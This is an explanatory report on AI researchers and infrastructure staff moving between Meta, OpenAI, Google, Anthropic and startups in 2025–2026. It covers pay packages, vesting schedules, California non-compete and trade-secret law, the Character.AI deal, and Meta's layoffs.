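The division has a surprisingly large effect on the number of chips that a simple network can connect. A switch with 64 ports at full speed can have 512 ports at an eighth of the speed. Consider a network with two layers of switches, in which each lower switch uses half its ports for chips and half for connections to the upper layer. Each upper switch can reach as many lower switches as it has ports. The maximum number of chips is therefore:

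- with 64 ports, 64 × 32 = 2,048
- with 512 ports, 512 × 256 = 131,072

OpenAI puts the second figure at about 131,000. A conventional network of that size would need three or four layers, and therefore more equipment to buy, power and repair.

MRC spreads the pieces of each transfer over hundreds of routes. If each transfer followed a single route, some links would become congested while others stood idle, and the eight networks would be of little use. The pieces can arrive out of order, but each carries its destination address in memory, so the receiving machine can put it in place immediately. If a piece goes missing, the sender stops using that route, which may have failed, and sends the piece again by another. It later tests the abandoned route to see whether it works again.

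MRC can avoid a failed route within microseconds, while a conventional network can take seconds or tens of seconds to settle on new routes. OpenAI reports that during some training runs, several links between switches failed briefly every minute without measurable effect. Its staff also restarted four of the upper switches while a recent model was training, without coordinating with the team running the job. If one of a chip's eight links fails, the chip loses an eighth of its maximum network speed and the job continues.

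OpenAI chose these examples and did not publish a full list of interruptions. MRC also deals only with the network, so engineers still need software like AXLearn to recover from broken chips. Pang has the most experience with that kind of software.

Pang had little to do with MRC's invention. OpenAI's Scaling team developed it over two years with Microsoft and four chip companies, and had deployed it on its largest Nvidia supercomputers by May, when he had been at OpenAI for less than three months. OpenAI's article does not mention him.

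### Why he could change companies within days

In many places, Meta could have delayed Pang's move with a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. English courts, for example, may enforce such a clause if it lasts no longer and covers no more than the employer reasonably needs.

California, where Meta and OpenAI both have their headquarters, voids almost all noncompete clauses. The rule, which dates from 1872 and is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, invalidates any contract to the extent that it stops someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exception is for owners who sell a business and promise not to compete with the buyer. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow restrictions on employees. Since January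 2024, the state has also treated these clauses as unenforceable no matter where the employee signed them, and employees can sue a company that tries to enforce one.

California employers therefore have to rely mainly on pay to keep people, such as shares that vest later or bonuses with a repayment clause. The state also limits repayment clauses in contracts signed from January 2026. A company can still reclaim part of a signing bonus, but the amount must shrink in proportion to the time worked, and the obligation can last no more than two years. Pang signed with Meta before this rule took effect. If he signed with OpenAI in 2026, the rule limits how far OpenAI could use a bonus to keep him.

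Trade-secret law restricts what a departing employee may take or reveal. A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors don't know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. California and federal law both allow a company to sue over the theft, disclosure or use of its trade secrets. Pang could not lawfully take Meta's code to OpenAI or reveal Meta's unpublished training methods, but he could use his general skill, including what years of failures had taught him about designing reliable systems.

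The boundary between the two is hard to draw for an engineer whose value lies in such experience. If Pang knows that Meta spent months on a method that failed, he may steer OpenAI away from it without copying any files. Courts in some states have accepted the "inevitable disclosure" argument, which lets a company keep a former employee out of a job they could hardly do without using its secrets. A California appeals court rejected that argument in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), reasoning that it would create a non-compete clause after the fact. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 likewise bars judges from restricting someone's new job merely because of what that person knows, and requires evidence of actual or threatened misuse.

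Copied files are the most familiar evidence of this kind. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to start a company that Uber bought. Uber settled the case in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

A dispute between xAI and OpenAI shows how much harder it is to sue over hiring itself. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging that it had recruited xAI employees to obtain secrets, including source code and methods for building data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. On 24 February 2026, the day before The Information reported Pang's move, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had made allegations about its former employees but had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself.

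On that reasoning, Meta could not have built a case against OpenAI from the months of recruiting alone, however much Pang knew about Meta's systems. It would have needed facts suggesting that OpenAI had sought, received or used Meta's secrets. None of the reports on his move mentions such an accusation.

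## Other expensive recruits who left Meta

Other well-paid recruits left Meta's new AI division before and after Pang. At least one researcher hired in the summer of 2025 quit within weeks. Two of the best-known recruits, Jiahui Yu and Andrew Tulloch, left in August and September 2026, each after about a year at Meta.

### The first exits, in August 2025

MSL was less than two months old when reporters began to notice departures. According to Christian in *The AI Researchers That Mark Zuckerberg Lured to Work for Him*, Wired identified three departing researchers: Ethan Knight, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal. Meta had recruited Knight and Verma from OpenAI, and both returned. Agarwal had worked at Google Brain and DeepMind before joining Meta a few months earlier, and Christian does not say where he went next.

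Meta disputed this account. According to Field, in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Meta spokesman Dave Arnold said that Knight, who stayed for less than a month, was the only active member of TBD Lab to have left. Arnold also said that Verma and Agarwal had never started there. A Meta spokesperson also told Wired that during intense recruiting some people decide to stay in their current job rather than start a new one.

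That could describe Verma, if he accepted Meta's offer and changed his mind before his first day. If so, he cannot have gone back to OpenAI after what Christian calls "a taste of Zuckerberg's management style". Agarwal is harder to classify because he already worked at Meta and did resign from it. In his farewell post he called it "a tough decision not to continue with the new Superintelligence TBD lab", which suggests he thought of himself as part of the lab. Meta may have meant only that he had not yet taken up his new role.

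The number of departures therefore depends on who counts as a member of the lab. Meta counted one, including only people who had begun work in TBD Lab. Wired counted three because it also included Verma and Agarwal. Counts as high as eight included people from the rest of MSL, a division of thousands, many of whom had worked on AI at Meta long before Zuckerberg's hiring campaign. One of these longtime employees, Chaya Nayak, a director of product management for generative AI, left for OpenAI. Another person who left, Rohan Varma (not to be confused with Avi Verma), also worked outside TBD Lab.

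The smaller counts are more useful for judging whether very high pay keeps people. Nayak was a longtime Meta employee, so that exit is weak evidence about the packages Meta offered to outsiders. Meta had recruited more than 50 researchers, engineers and other staff by October 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by TipRanks, so even three departures would be a small share.

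Nobody has published a pay figure for Knight, Verma or Agarwal. Knight probably received very little of what Meta promised him. He stayed less than a month, so he reached at most one of Meta's quarterly vesting dates, and new employees may have to skip the first one, as Powell McCormick did. He could have kept a signing bonus only if his contract let him. He left about eight months before MSL released its first model, so Meta got almost nothing from hiring him.

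The three said little about why they left. Agarwal wrote that after seven and a half years at Google and Meta he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk", and quoted Zuckerberg's advice that the biggest risk is not taking any. Christian links the exits to reports of micromanagement and chaos in Meta's AI work, but none of the three gave this as his reason. People in the industry told The Verge that some researchers had refused Meta's offers, particularly for TBD Lab, because they cared more about working somewhere that shared their values. Field does not connect this with Knight or Verma.

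Meta nearly lost a more important recruit, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and was one of the OpenAI researchers on Zuckerberg's list of 30 June. The Financial Times reported that soon after arriving at Meta he considered returning to OpenAI, and even signed employment papers to go back. In late July Zuckerberg named him chief scientist of MSL, saying that Zhao had been the lead scientist from the start and that Meta was now making the role formal. Both accounts could be true, since a threat to leave would have given Meta a good reason to formalise a role it had already promised him. If the Financial Times is right, money alone had not persuaded Zhao to stay, and the title may have helped.

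### Jiahui Yu

Yu was also on the June list, and he stayed long enough for Meta to release several models he had worked on. He studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and earned a doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. At Google DeepMind he co-led multimodal work on Gemini, which handles images and sound as well as text. In 2023 he moved to OpenAI, where he led research on perception for GPT-4o and later helped lead work on the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. These details come from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026).

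Yu's pay is unknown. The article's headline says that Zuckerberg spent 700 million yuan, or about $100 million, to hire him, but 智东西 guessed this from the public argument between Altman and Meta over $100 million offers. It infers that Yu very likely received one, but cites no one who knew his terms. It also mistakenly attributes Bosworth's side of the argument to Andy Stone.

He joined in June 2025, helped set up TBD Lab and led its multimodal work. In his farewell post he said he was proud of the multimodal team's work on Muse Spark, its voice mode, the image generator Muse Image and the video generator Muse Video. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, and Muse Image and Muse Video in early July. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index, which combines results from many tests, up from 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. This put it between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6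 and Claude Opus 4.6.

An index of general ability does not measure the multimodal work separately, and many other people built Muse Spark. But the team Yu led finished what it was working on, which makes his case very different from Knight's. Meta got several products from his 14 months of work.

He announced his departure on 13 August 2026 (14 August in Beijing). He wrote that he wanted to put all his effort into something he had come to see as crucial to humanity's future but that few people were exploring. He planned to start a company but did not say what it would do.

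智东西 takes Yu's exit, along with those of Pang and another researcher who moved to OpenAI, as a sign that Zuckerberg's enormous pay packages were no longer keeping people. His is weak evidence for that because he left to start a company, and someone who wants to do that may leave at almost any salary. Meta can raise its pay to match a competitor's offer, but it can't give him his own company to run. Yu may still have been unhappy at Meta, since people who leave to start companies rarely criticise their old employer in public.

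### Andrew Tulloch and the $1.5 billion offer

Tulloch became famous for refusing an offer. He grew up in Perth, Australia, and studied mathematics at the University of Sydney and at Cambridge, according to his personal website (Tulloch, in *Andrew Tulloch*). He worked on machine learning systems at Meta for 11 years, then left in 2023 for OpenAI, where he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. In 2025 he co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

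Zuckerberg first tried to buy the startup. When Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of its employees, including Tulloch. According to the Wall Street Journal, Meta offered Tulloch a package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. He turned it down. In August 2025 Christian described a refusal, evidently this one, as an embarrassment for Zuckerberg.

The package could pay up to $1.5 billion with top bonuses and, according to the Journal, extraordinary stock performance. Stone disputed the report but also said that the size of any compensation package depends on the stock rising, according to TipRanks. This helps explain how Meta and the Journal could describe the same offer so differently.

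Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta offered $450 million in shares at the current price and bonuses of up to $25 million a year for six years. If the share price tripled and Tulloch earned every bonus, he would receive:

3 × $450 million + 6 × $25 million = $1.5 billion

If the share price stayed flat and he earned half of each bonus, he would receive $525 million, about a third as much. A reporter could accurately say this offer was worth up to $1.5 billion, and Meta could reasonably object to the figure. Meta has not published the real terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it objected to the assumptions or to something more basic.

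Tulloch changed his mind within months. The Journal reported on 11 October 2025 that he was leaving for Meta, and Thinking Machines confirmed his departure. A spokesperson said he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons", according to Reuters, which could not immediately verify the report. He joined TBD Lab on terms that neither he nor Meta has disclosed.

Some coverage of Tulloch's exit didn't clearly distinguish the offer he refused from the pay he accepted. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* says that Meta hired him with a package reportedly worth as much as $1.5 billion, but says a few paragraphs later that he had turned it down. Pearl (2026), in *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta*, is more careful and says his pay is not known. He may have accepted much less than the reported offer, or negotiated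 something he liked better, so his exit isn't evidence that $1.5 billion failed to keep someone at Meta.

#### The launch of the Muse agent

On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, which Wheatley (2026) describes in *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* as a personal AI agent. Meta had used the name for its models since April. With a user's permission, the agent can send emails, shop on the web and carry out other tasks. Pearl compares it to OpenClaw, Steinberger's agent, and writes that Meta aimed it at mainstream users rather than developers or AI specialists. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Meta released a new family of open-source models with it. This was a return to Meta's practice with Llama.

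Tulloch told colleagues the next day that he was leaving but didn't say where he was going, according to the Journal's first report, as summarised in 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Albergotti, who broke the news for Semafor, cites one person briefed on the matter and says that Tulloch had been delaying his departure until Meta successfully launched Muse. Neither outlet reports a reason for his departure, and no one has described what he did on the agent or its models.

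#### Whether he joined Anthropic

On 10 September the Journal reported that Tulloch was joining Anthropic, citing people familiar with the situation. Neither company had confirmed this at the time, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. Tulloch's own website still listed him at TBD Lab that day, but it was probably out of date, since he had already told colleagues he was leaving.

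The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) adds that he would work on performance and inference, which means making models faster and cheaper to train and run. This would suit someone who had spent years on machine learning systems. But the article gives no source for the job description, and it appeared a day after the Journal's report, so it may not be independent. The move to Anthropic is likely, but the reports of it rest on unnamed sources.

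### Whether the timing means anything

The table shows the five cases. The releases listed for each person are those MSL put out while he was at Meta, and he did not necessarily work on all of them.

| Recruit | Came from | Reported offer | Time at Meta | MSL releases during that time | Next job | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Knight | OpenAI | None reported | Less than a month | None | OpenAI | None |
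| Avi Verma | OpenAI | None reported | Never started at TBD Lab, according to Meta | None | OpenAI | None |
| Rishabh Agarwal | Google DeepMind | None reported | A few months, but none at TBD Lab, according to Meta | None | Not reported at the time | "A different kind of risk" |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | About $100 million, a guess | 14 months | Muse Spark, Muse Image, Muse Video, Muse Code | His own company | To work on a neglected problem |
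| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion, disputed and refused; final terms unknown | 11 months | The same models and products, and the Muse agent | Anthropic, according to the Journal | None |

Yu and Tulloch both left close to their first anniversary and soon after a launch. They may have been waiting for shares to vest or for a project to finish, or the timing may be a coincidence.

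#### Vesting

Yu left in his fifteenth month, when any one-year cliff or repayment clause had probably expired. Tulloch left about a month before his first anniversary. With a one-year cliff, he would have lost all his shares by not waiting that month, so he probably had no cliff, unless Anthropic agreed to make up the loss. Anthropic might have been able to afford that, since TNW reported in August that it already paid the highest salaries in the industry.

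Yu announced his exit two days before 15 August, one of Meta's regular quarterly vesting dates. His last day is not public, but he may well have stayed on the payroll over the weekend. If he had $100 million in shares vesting over four years, one instalment would be worth about $6 million, a very good reason to wait two days. Tulloch left 25 days after the same date and 67 days before the next one. No more of his shares would have vested on the regular schedule because he stayed into September, so something else must explain those extra weeks.

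Pang also left in the week after a vesting date, 15 February, so two of the three best-documented exits came within seven days of one. There are four vesting dates a year, and these dates plus the seven days on either side of each cover 60 days, or about 16% of the year. If all three men had picked their dates at random, the chance of at least two falling in those periods would be about 7%. This suggests that vesting may have influenced the timing, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the seven-day window was chosen after the dates were known, and three famous people are not a fair sample of everyone who left.

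#### Finishing a project

There is direct evidence that Tulloch waited for a launch, but not that any of the others did. Albergotti's source said he waited, and the dates fit, though the source may have been guessing at his intentions. Tulloch may have wanted to see the work through or to get public credit for a finished launch. Meta may also have asked him to wait so that news of his exit would not overshadow the product, or his next job may have started in September.

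The dates alone would prove much less, because Meta launched products so often. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Image, Muse Video and an update to Muse Spark in July, then its first coding agent, Muse Code, on 5 August. The Muse agent followed on 8 September. If a company launches something every 30 days, a person who quits on a random day has nearly an even chance of quitting in the two weeks after a launch, but only about a one in 30 chance of quitting the day after one.

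Yu's announcement came eight days after the launch of Muse Code, which is unremarkable given these odds. He is not known to have worked on it, and his own team's latest models had come out more than a month before. He may have waited for those models and then spent a few weeks handing over his work, but there is no testimony that he did. Pang left about seven weeks before Muse Spark came out, so he did not wait for its launch.

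#### Other explanations

In Fortune (2024), the computer scientist Erik Meijer suggested that a cluster of departures from Meta that spring might reflect the timing of yearly performance reviews. Employees often wait to learn their rating and bonus before they resign. But a review early in the year would not explain exits in August and September.

The one-year mark may also mean less than it seems to. Meta hired most of these recruits within a few months of each other, so anyone who left in the summer or early autumn of 2026 would have been near their first anniversary. People would probably describe any exit from the tenth to the fourteenth month as "about a year", and some exits will fall within that five-month range whatever the reasons for them.

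#### What would settle it

Meta has most of the evidence on whether vesting drives the timing of departures. It knows the start date, vesting schedule, notice date and last day of work for each of its 50 or more recruits. If vesting drives the timing, last days should cluster just after each person's own vesting dates, even for people on nonstandard schedules and in months without a launch.

If people wait to finish a project before leaving, their exits should follow the launch of their own project, not other launches. The best test would be a delayed launch. If a company postponed a team's product from June to August, members who had planned to leave after the launch should stay until August, while those waiting only for shares should leave on the original vesting date. If the timing is due to chance, exits should be spread across the calendar, unrelated to launches or vesting dates.

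In Tulloch's case, the most useful fact would be the date he accepted his next job. Albergotti's account of a delayed departure would be more credible if Tulloch accepted in July or early August and stayed at Meta until 9 September. If he accepted in the first week of September, he may have left as soon as he could, in which case the launch the day before he left would be a coincidence.

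## Moves between other labs, and from OpenAI to Meta

Pang, Yu and Tulloch each stayed at Meta for 14 months or less, which could be a sign of trouble at Meta or normal for the industry in 2025 and 2026. In several well-known moves in 2026, Meta's competitors also lost similar people, some of them to Meta, which would be surprising if Meta were the main problem. Google lost a researcher whose return had cost it about $2.7 billion, and OpenAI lost researchers and data centre specialists to Meta.

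### Noam Shazeer and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer has left Google three times. He joined in December 2000 and worked on the search engine's spelling correction. He left in 2009. According to 字母榜, he returned in 2012 after he had lunch at Google with his wife and happened to sit near Jeff Dean and the early Google Brain team. In 2017 he and seven colleagues published the transformer design. He was an early developer of the mixture of experts, a technique that Apple later tested in many experiments.

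In 2021 Shazeer left Google again, with his colleague Daniel De Freitas. Google had reportedly refused to release Meena, a chatbot they had helped build, because of concerns about safety and fairness. Shazeer had predicted in an internal memo that such chatbots could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars. He and De Freitas founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities. In March 2023 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

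Google rehired both founders in August 2024. As part of the deal, Character.AI gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model technology, so it could still use the technology or license it to others, according to Reuters' *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (2024). *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that thirty researchers from the startup's staff of roughly 130 moved to Google to work on the Gemini models. The startup kept its chatbots but stopped developing its own models and planned to rely on free ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

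Google did not buy Character.AI or take a stake in it. In May 2025 the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal this way to avoid a formal merger review (Sisco, 2025, *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*). The investigation was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. Microsoft had paid $650 million for a similar deal with Inflection five months before Google's.

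### What the $2.7 billion paid for

The Wall Street Journal reported the $2.7 billion figure, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*. OODA Loop's *The New A.I. Deal* gives a total of $3 billion, citing two people with knowledge of the deal. About $2.5 billion of that would buy out Character.AI's shareholders. Shazeer owned 30% to 40% of the company, so he stood to receive between $750 million and $1 billion. The Journal's source put his gain at hundreds of millions.

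| Recipient | Approximate amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | $750 million to $1 billion | His 30% to 40% of the shares |
| Other shareholders | $1.5 billion to $1.75 billion | The remaining 60% to 70% |
| Character.AI | $200 million to $500 million | Probably funding to continue in business |

The last row shows what remains of either total after the buyout. Character.AI confirmed that it would receive new funding but did not disclose the amount.

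The deal made Shazeer very rich because it paid him for his shares in a company he had founded three years earlier. The other shareholders got the same price, $88 a share. This was roughly two and a half times the price in the 2023 funding round, so investors who put in $150 million then would have received about $375 million. Google paid Shazeer separately for his work after he returned, on terms that are not public.

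Part of the price was in effect a payment for hiring him. The Journal reported that his return was a condition of the deal, and Google probably would not have paid so much without it. His shares were worth $300 million to $400 million at Character.AI's 2023 valuation of $1 billion, and Google's price added $450 million to $600 million. At most, about that much was a reward for coming back, and it was less if Character.AI had become more valuable since 2023 for other reasons.

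Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, asked the Journal whether Shazeer was "20 times as good as other people". That is a reasonable question about the price of hiring him, but the $2.7 billion is no basis for answering it, because most of it went to other people and Google also got De Freitas, 30 researchers and the licence.

The $2.7 billion gave Shazeer much less reason to stay at Google than unvested shares gave Pang to stay at Meta. Once Google's money had bought his Character.AI shares, Shazeer could leave and keep the money unless his contract required him to stay for a certain time, and no such requirement is publicly known.

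### Shazeer's move to OpenAI

Shazeer announced on 17 June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, 22 months after the Character.AI deal. His first two periods at Google had each lasted about nine years. He co-led Gemini and was a key figure in Google's efforts to catch up with ChatGPT, according to *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026).

At OpenAI, Shazeer leads research on model architecture, the basic design of a model. He will look for new designs and continue to improve the transformer, according to 龙's summary of a report by The Information (*谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*). Altman publicly welcomed him and wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's founding and had waited ten years.

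Shazeer did not explain his decision. In the announcement quoted by ITWeb, he called it "a difficult decision" and praised his colleagues at Google. 虎嗅网's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) attributes his departure to Google's bureaucracy. According to the article, each new chat product went through months of review by several departments, and Shazeer preferred OpenAI's quick releases. 龙 also mentions friction with some colleagues over his political posts.

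The argument about bureaucracy is plausible because he reportedly left Google in 2021 over a blocked product. But he knew how Google worked when he returned in 2024, and research on architecture has little to do with product launches. The new job alone could have attracted him. OpenAI may also have offered him a large share award shortly before its planned IPO, but his pay there is not public. He had already made hundreds of millions of dollars, so he probably cared less about his next pay package than Pang did.

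Google's deal looked worse in October 2026, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, less than 1% of what Google had paid. In *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, Siegler (2026) calls Google's deal a "complete and total fail". He argues that Google got less than two years of Shazeer's work and a licence that is now effectively worthless, partly because Google had taken the startup's best people.

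This is too harsh on Google in one respect. The 2026 asset sale doesn't show how useful Character.AI's technology was to Google in 2024, because the company had since had two bad years and any language model from 2024 would have lost most of its value by then. Siegler counts the other people who came with Shazeer as a loss to the startup but not as a gain for Google, and he leaves out Gemini's progress while Shazeer was one of its leaders. Google might consider that progress worth the price, although no outsider can say how much of it was due to Shazeer.

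His departure did not clearly cause the bankruptcy either. Character.AI faced lawsuits from families who linked its chatbots to the deaths of young users, and some of the safety problems predated the deal. According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure but that its business was unsustainable even without them.

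### Luke Metz and Barret Zoph

Luke Metz made almost the reverse of Pang's move when he left OpenAI for MSL in August 2026. He had helped develop an early form of ChatGPT at OpenAI, according to 观点新媒体's *Meta吸纳OpenAI前研究员卢克·梅茨加入超级智能实验室* (2026). He first left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, where Tulloch worked before joining Meta. Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

In *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, Fried (2026) confirmed the hire through one unnamed source. Metz was due to start that week and report to Wang, according to 新浪财经's summary of the story, *Meta 确认聘用 OpenAI 资深员工卢克・梅茨* (2026). Nobody has reported what Meta agreed to pay him.

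Barret Zoph was a vice president at OpenAI, responsible for the later stages of training, before he helped found Thinking Machines. He and Metz returned to OpenAI together in January 2026, six months after investors valued their startup at $12 billion. Both left again in August, but Zoph went to Google, according to the Journal, as relayed by 凤凰网科技.

Metz and Zoph stayed at OpenAI for about seven months, as long as Pang had stayed at Meta. Neither man's reasons for leaving are public. They left in the same month, so they may have shared a complaint about OpenAI, but they chose different employers, so each may instead have received a better offer.

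OpenAI's pay rules may have made it easier for Metz and Zoph to leave. The company told staff in December 2025 that it was dropping its vesting cliff, and the two men returned the next month. If their shares vested monthly over four years, each had received 7 of 48 instalments, or about 15% of the award, when he left. With a one-year cliff, each would have left with none of those shares and might have waited until January 2027 to leave. But they may have negotiated different terms, as senior recruits often do.

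### OpenAI's computing group

Meta hired data centre staff from OpenAI as well as researchers. The Information reported on 9 April 2026 that Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan had left OpenAI, and Bloomberg reported the next day that all three were joining Meta. They had worked on Stargate, a project meant to set up hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centre capacity. Meta was spending on a similar scale, so their experience was useful to it.

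Saharan was back at OpenAI by late June, less than 12 weeks after The Information reported that he had left. People online have speculated about why he returned, but his reasons have not been confirmed. He may not have spent much of that time at Meta, since Bloomberg described the move as planned.

If Saharan did start in April, he had probably received little Meta stock by the time he returned to OpenAI in June. If his award followed the same pattern as Powell McCormick's, his first shares would have vested on 15 August rather than in May, so he would have given up the entire award by leaving. Either OpenAI offered him enough to make up for it, or he wanted his old job badly enough to accept the loss. Hoeschele and Hemani are not known to have followed him.

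### Jeff Dean and other exits

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three other senior researchers to found an AI company, according to the Journal's account in 凤凰网科技. He had worked at Google since 1999, far longer than anyone else discussed here had stayed in one job, so it is hard to say that Google failed to keep him. Yu, who left Meta the same month, also wanted his own company. Dean left two months after Shazeer, but there is no evidence that one departure caused the other.

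Among the best-known moves of 2026, Anthropic gained more people than it lost. In April it hired Eric Boyd, a former Microsoft executive, to run its infrastructure, a job similar to Pang's at Meta. In May it hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's co-founders, to work on the main stage of training for its Claude models. But a higher salary would probably not have kept an Anthropic researcher who resigned on 8 September out of fear that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might be unable to control.

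### Lengths of stay and directions of travel

The table sets these moves beside the exits from Meta in the same year.

| Month in 2026 | Who moved | From | To | Time in the job they left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Luke Metz, Barret Zoph | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | About a year |
| February | Ruoming Pang | Meta | OpenAI | 7 months |
| April | Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani, Anuj Saharan | OpenAI | Meta | Not reported |
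| By late June | Anuj Saharan | Meta | OpenAI | Less than 3 months |
| June | Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI | 22 months |
| August | Luke Metz | OpenAI | Meta | About 7 months |
| August | Barret Zoph | OpenAI | Google | About 7 months |
| August | Jeff Dean | Google | His own company | 27 years |
| August | Jiahui Yu | Meta | His own company | 14 months |
| September | Andrew Tulloch | Meta | Anthropic, according to the Journal | 11 months |

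In these moves, OpenAI gained five people and lost five, while Meta gained four and lost four. Saharan counts as both an arrival and a departure for each company, as do Metz and Zoph for OpenAI. The two companies were hiring from each other, sometimes the same person within a few months, and the totals don't show a steady flow of talent from Meta to OpenAI.

Two of OpenAI's recruits also left as quickly as Pang left Meta, with no reported nine-figure package from either OpenAI or their next employers. That makes it harder to blame Pang's exit on something specific to Meta, such as Wang's leadership or the repeated reorganisations. The more general explanation is that a few companies kept making offers to the same small group of people, and California law let those people accept at once.

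But the table lists famous people whose moves made the news, and it would leave out someone who stayed in a job for five years. The moves also differ in importance. Yu and Tulloch had helped build Meta's new models, while three of Meta's four gains were specialists in computing capacity, one of whom soon left. Company-wide retention rates would better show whether Meta loses people faster than its competitors do.

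The timing of Metz's choice is still informative. MSL had not released a model when Pang left in February, but it had released several by August, when Metz chose Meta over staying at OpenAI. Meta's progress may have made it more attractive, or it may simply have offered more money. Yu and Tulloch had worked on the new models but still left within weeks of Metz's arrival.

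## Retention at Meta after Pang's exit

Mat Velloso, who headed the developer platform at MSL, and Russ Salakhutdinov, a vice president of generative AI research, announced their departures from Meta at about the same time as Pang. Wallstreetcn's *Pang Ruoming leaves Meta to join OpenAI* (2026) presented these three exits, along with LeCun's in November 2025, as a worsening exodus.

Only Pang and Velloso had joined during the hiring campaign of summer 2025. Velloso came from Google DeepMind that July, so he stayed about as long as Pang did. He ran a product for outside software developers. His pay is not known.

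Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former AI director at Apple, had worked at Meta for two years. He later praised how much TBD Lab had done in a short time, so he probably did not leave because he thought the new lab was failing. LeCun had been at Meta since 2013, when it set up its research group FAIR under him, and left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Neither man's exit is good evidence about the pay packages of 2025, because Meta had hired both before it began making such offers.

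The same is true of Aparna Ramani, who announced her exit in April. Two of the expensive recruits, Yu and Tulloch, left in August and September. Luke Metz arrived from OpenAI in August.

### Layoffs and forced transfers

Far more people were unhappy at Meta that spring, most of them ordinary engineers. Meta filled much of Maher Saba's new applied AI engineering organisation by transferring existing staff without asking them. Boing Boing's *Meta lays off thousands, monitors workers, increases the snack budget* (2026) puts the unit at roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers. Much of their new work was data labelling, which means preparing training examples, a job Scale AI hires outside workers to do. Employees said they had been "drafted", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Floats Bigger Snack Budget After AI Shakeup Tanks Employee Morale*.

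IBTimes UK estimates that about 10% of all Meta employees were transferred, while Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates 20% to 30% of software engineers. Both could be roughly right, since many of Meta's employees are not engineers. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, and 6,500 people is about 8% of them. It would also be 20% to 30% of the engineers if Meta had between about 22,000 and 33,000 of them.

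On 20 May Meta also laid off about 10% of its staff. Meta (2026) reported $1.18 billion in severance costs for around 8,000 people, or nearly $150,000 each. Another issue of Gergely's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, relays a Reuters report that Meta had originally considered shrinking many teams by 60% through layoffs and transfers, assuming that AI would let the smaller teams do the same work. The plan had one round in May and another in November, but Zuckerberg cut it back the night before the first.

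Some employees Meta meant to keep also started looking for other jobs. British law requires a company to notify employees who might lose their jobs in a mass layoff. Meta withdrew many of these notices a few weeks after sending them, but Gergely reports that the recipients had already begun to look elsewhere. Engineers who had kept their old roles were also interviewing, because they had seen experienced colleagues moved to data labelling without warning.

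Meta's headcount fell from 78,865 in December 2025 to 75,472 at the end of June, and the June figure still included the roughly 8,000 people laid off in May. Other departures therefore exceeded hiring by about 3,400 in six months. Some of those departures were due to smaller job cuts, so the number of resignations isn't clear. Most of the resignations that Gergely describes may have come after June.

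### Counteroffers and retention grants

Long-serving engineers told Gergely that Meta traditionally did not bargain with people who resigned. In the summer of 2026, it began to offer some resigning employees one-off share grants to stay. He spoke with seven people who knew about these offers, all staff or principal engineers, the two levels above senior engineer. They knew of no similar offers at lower levels.

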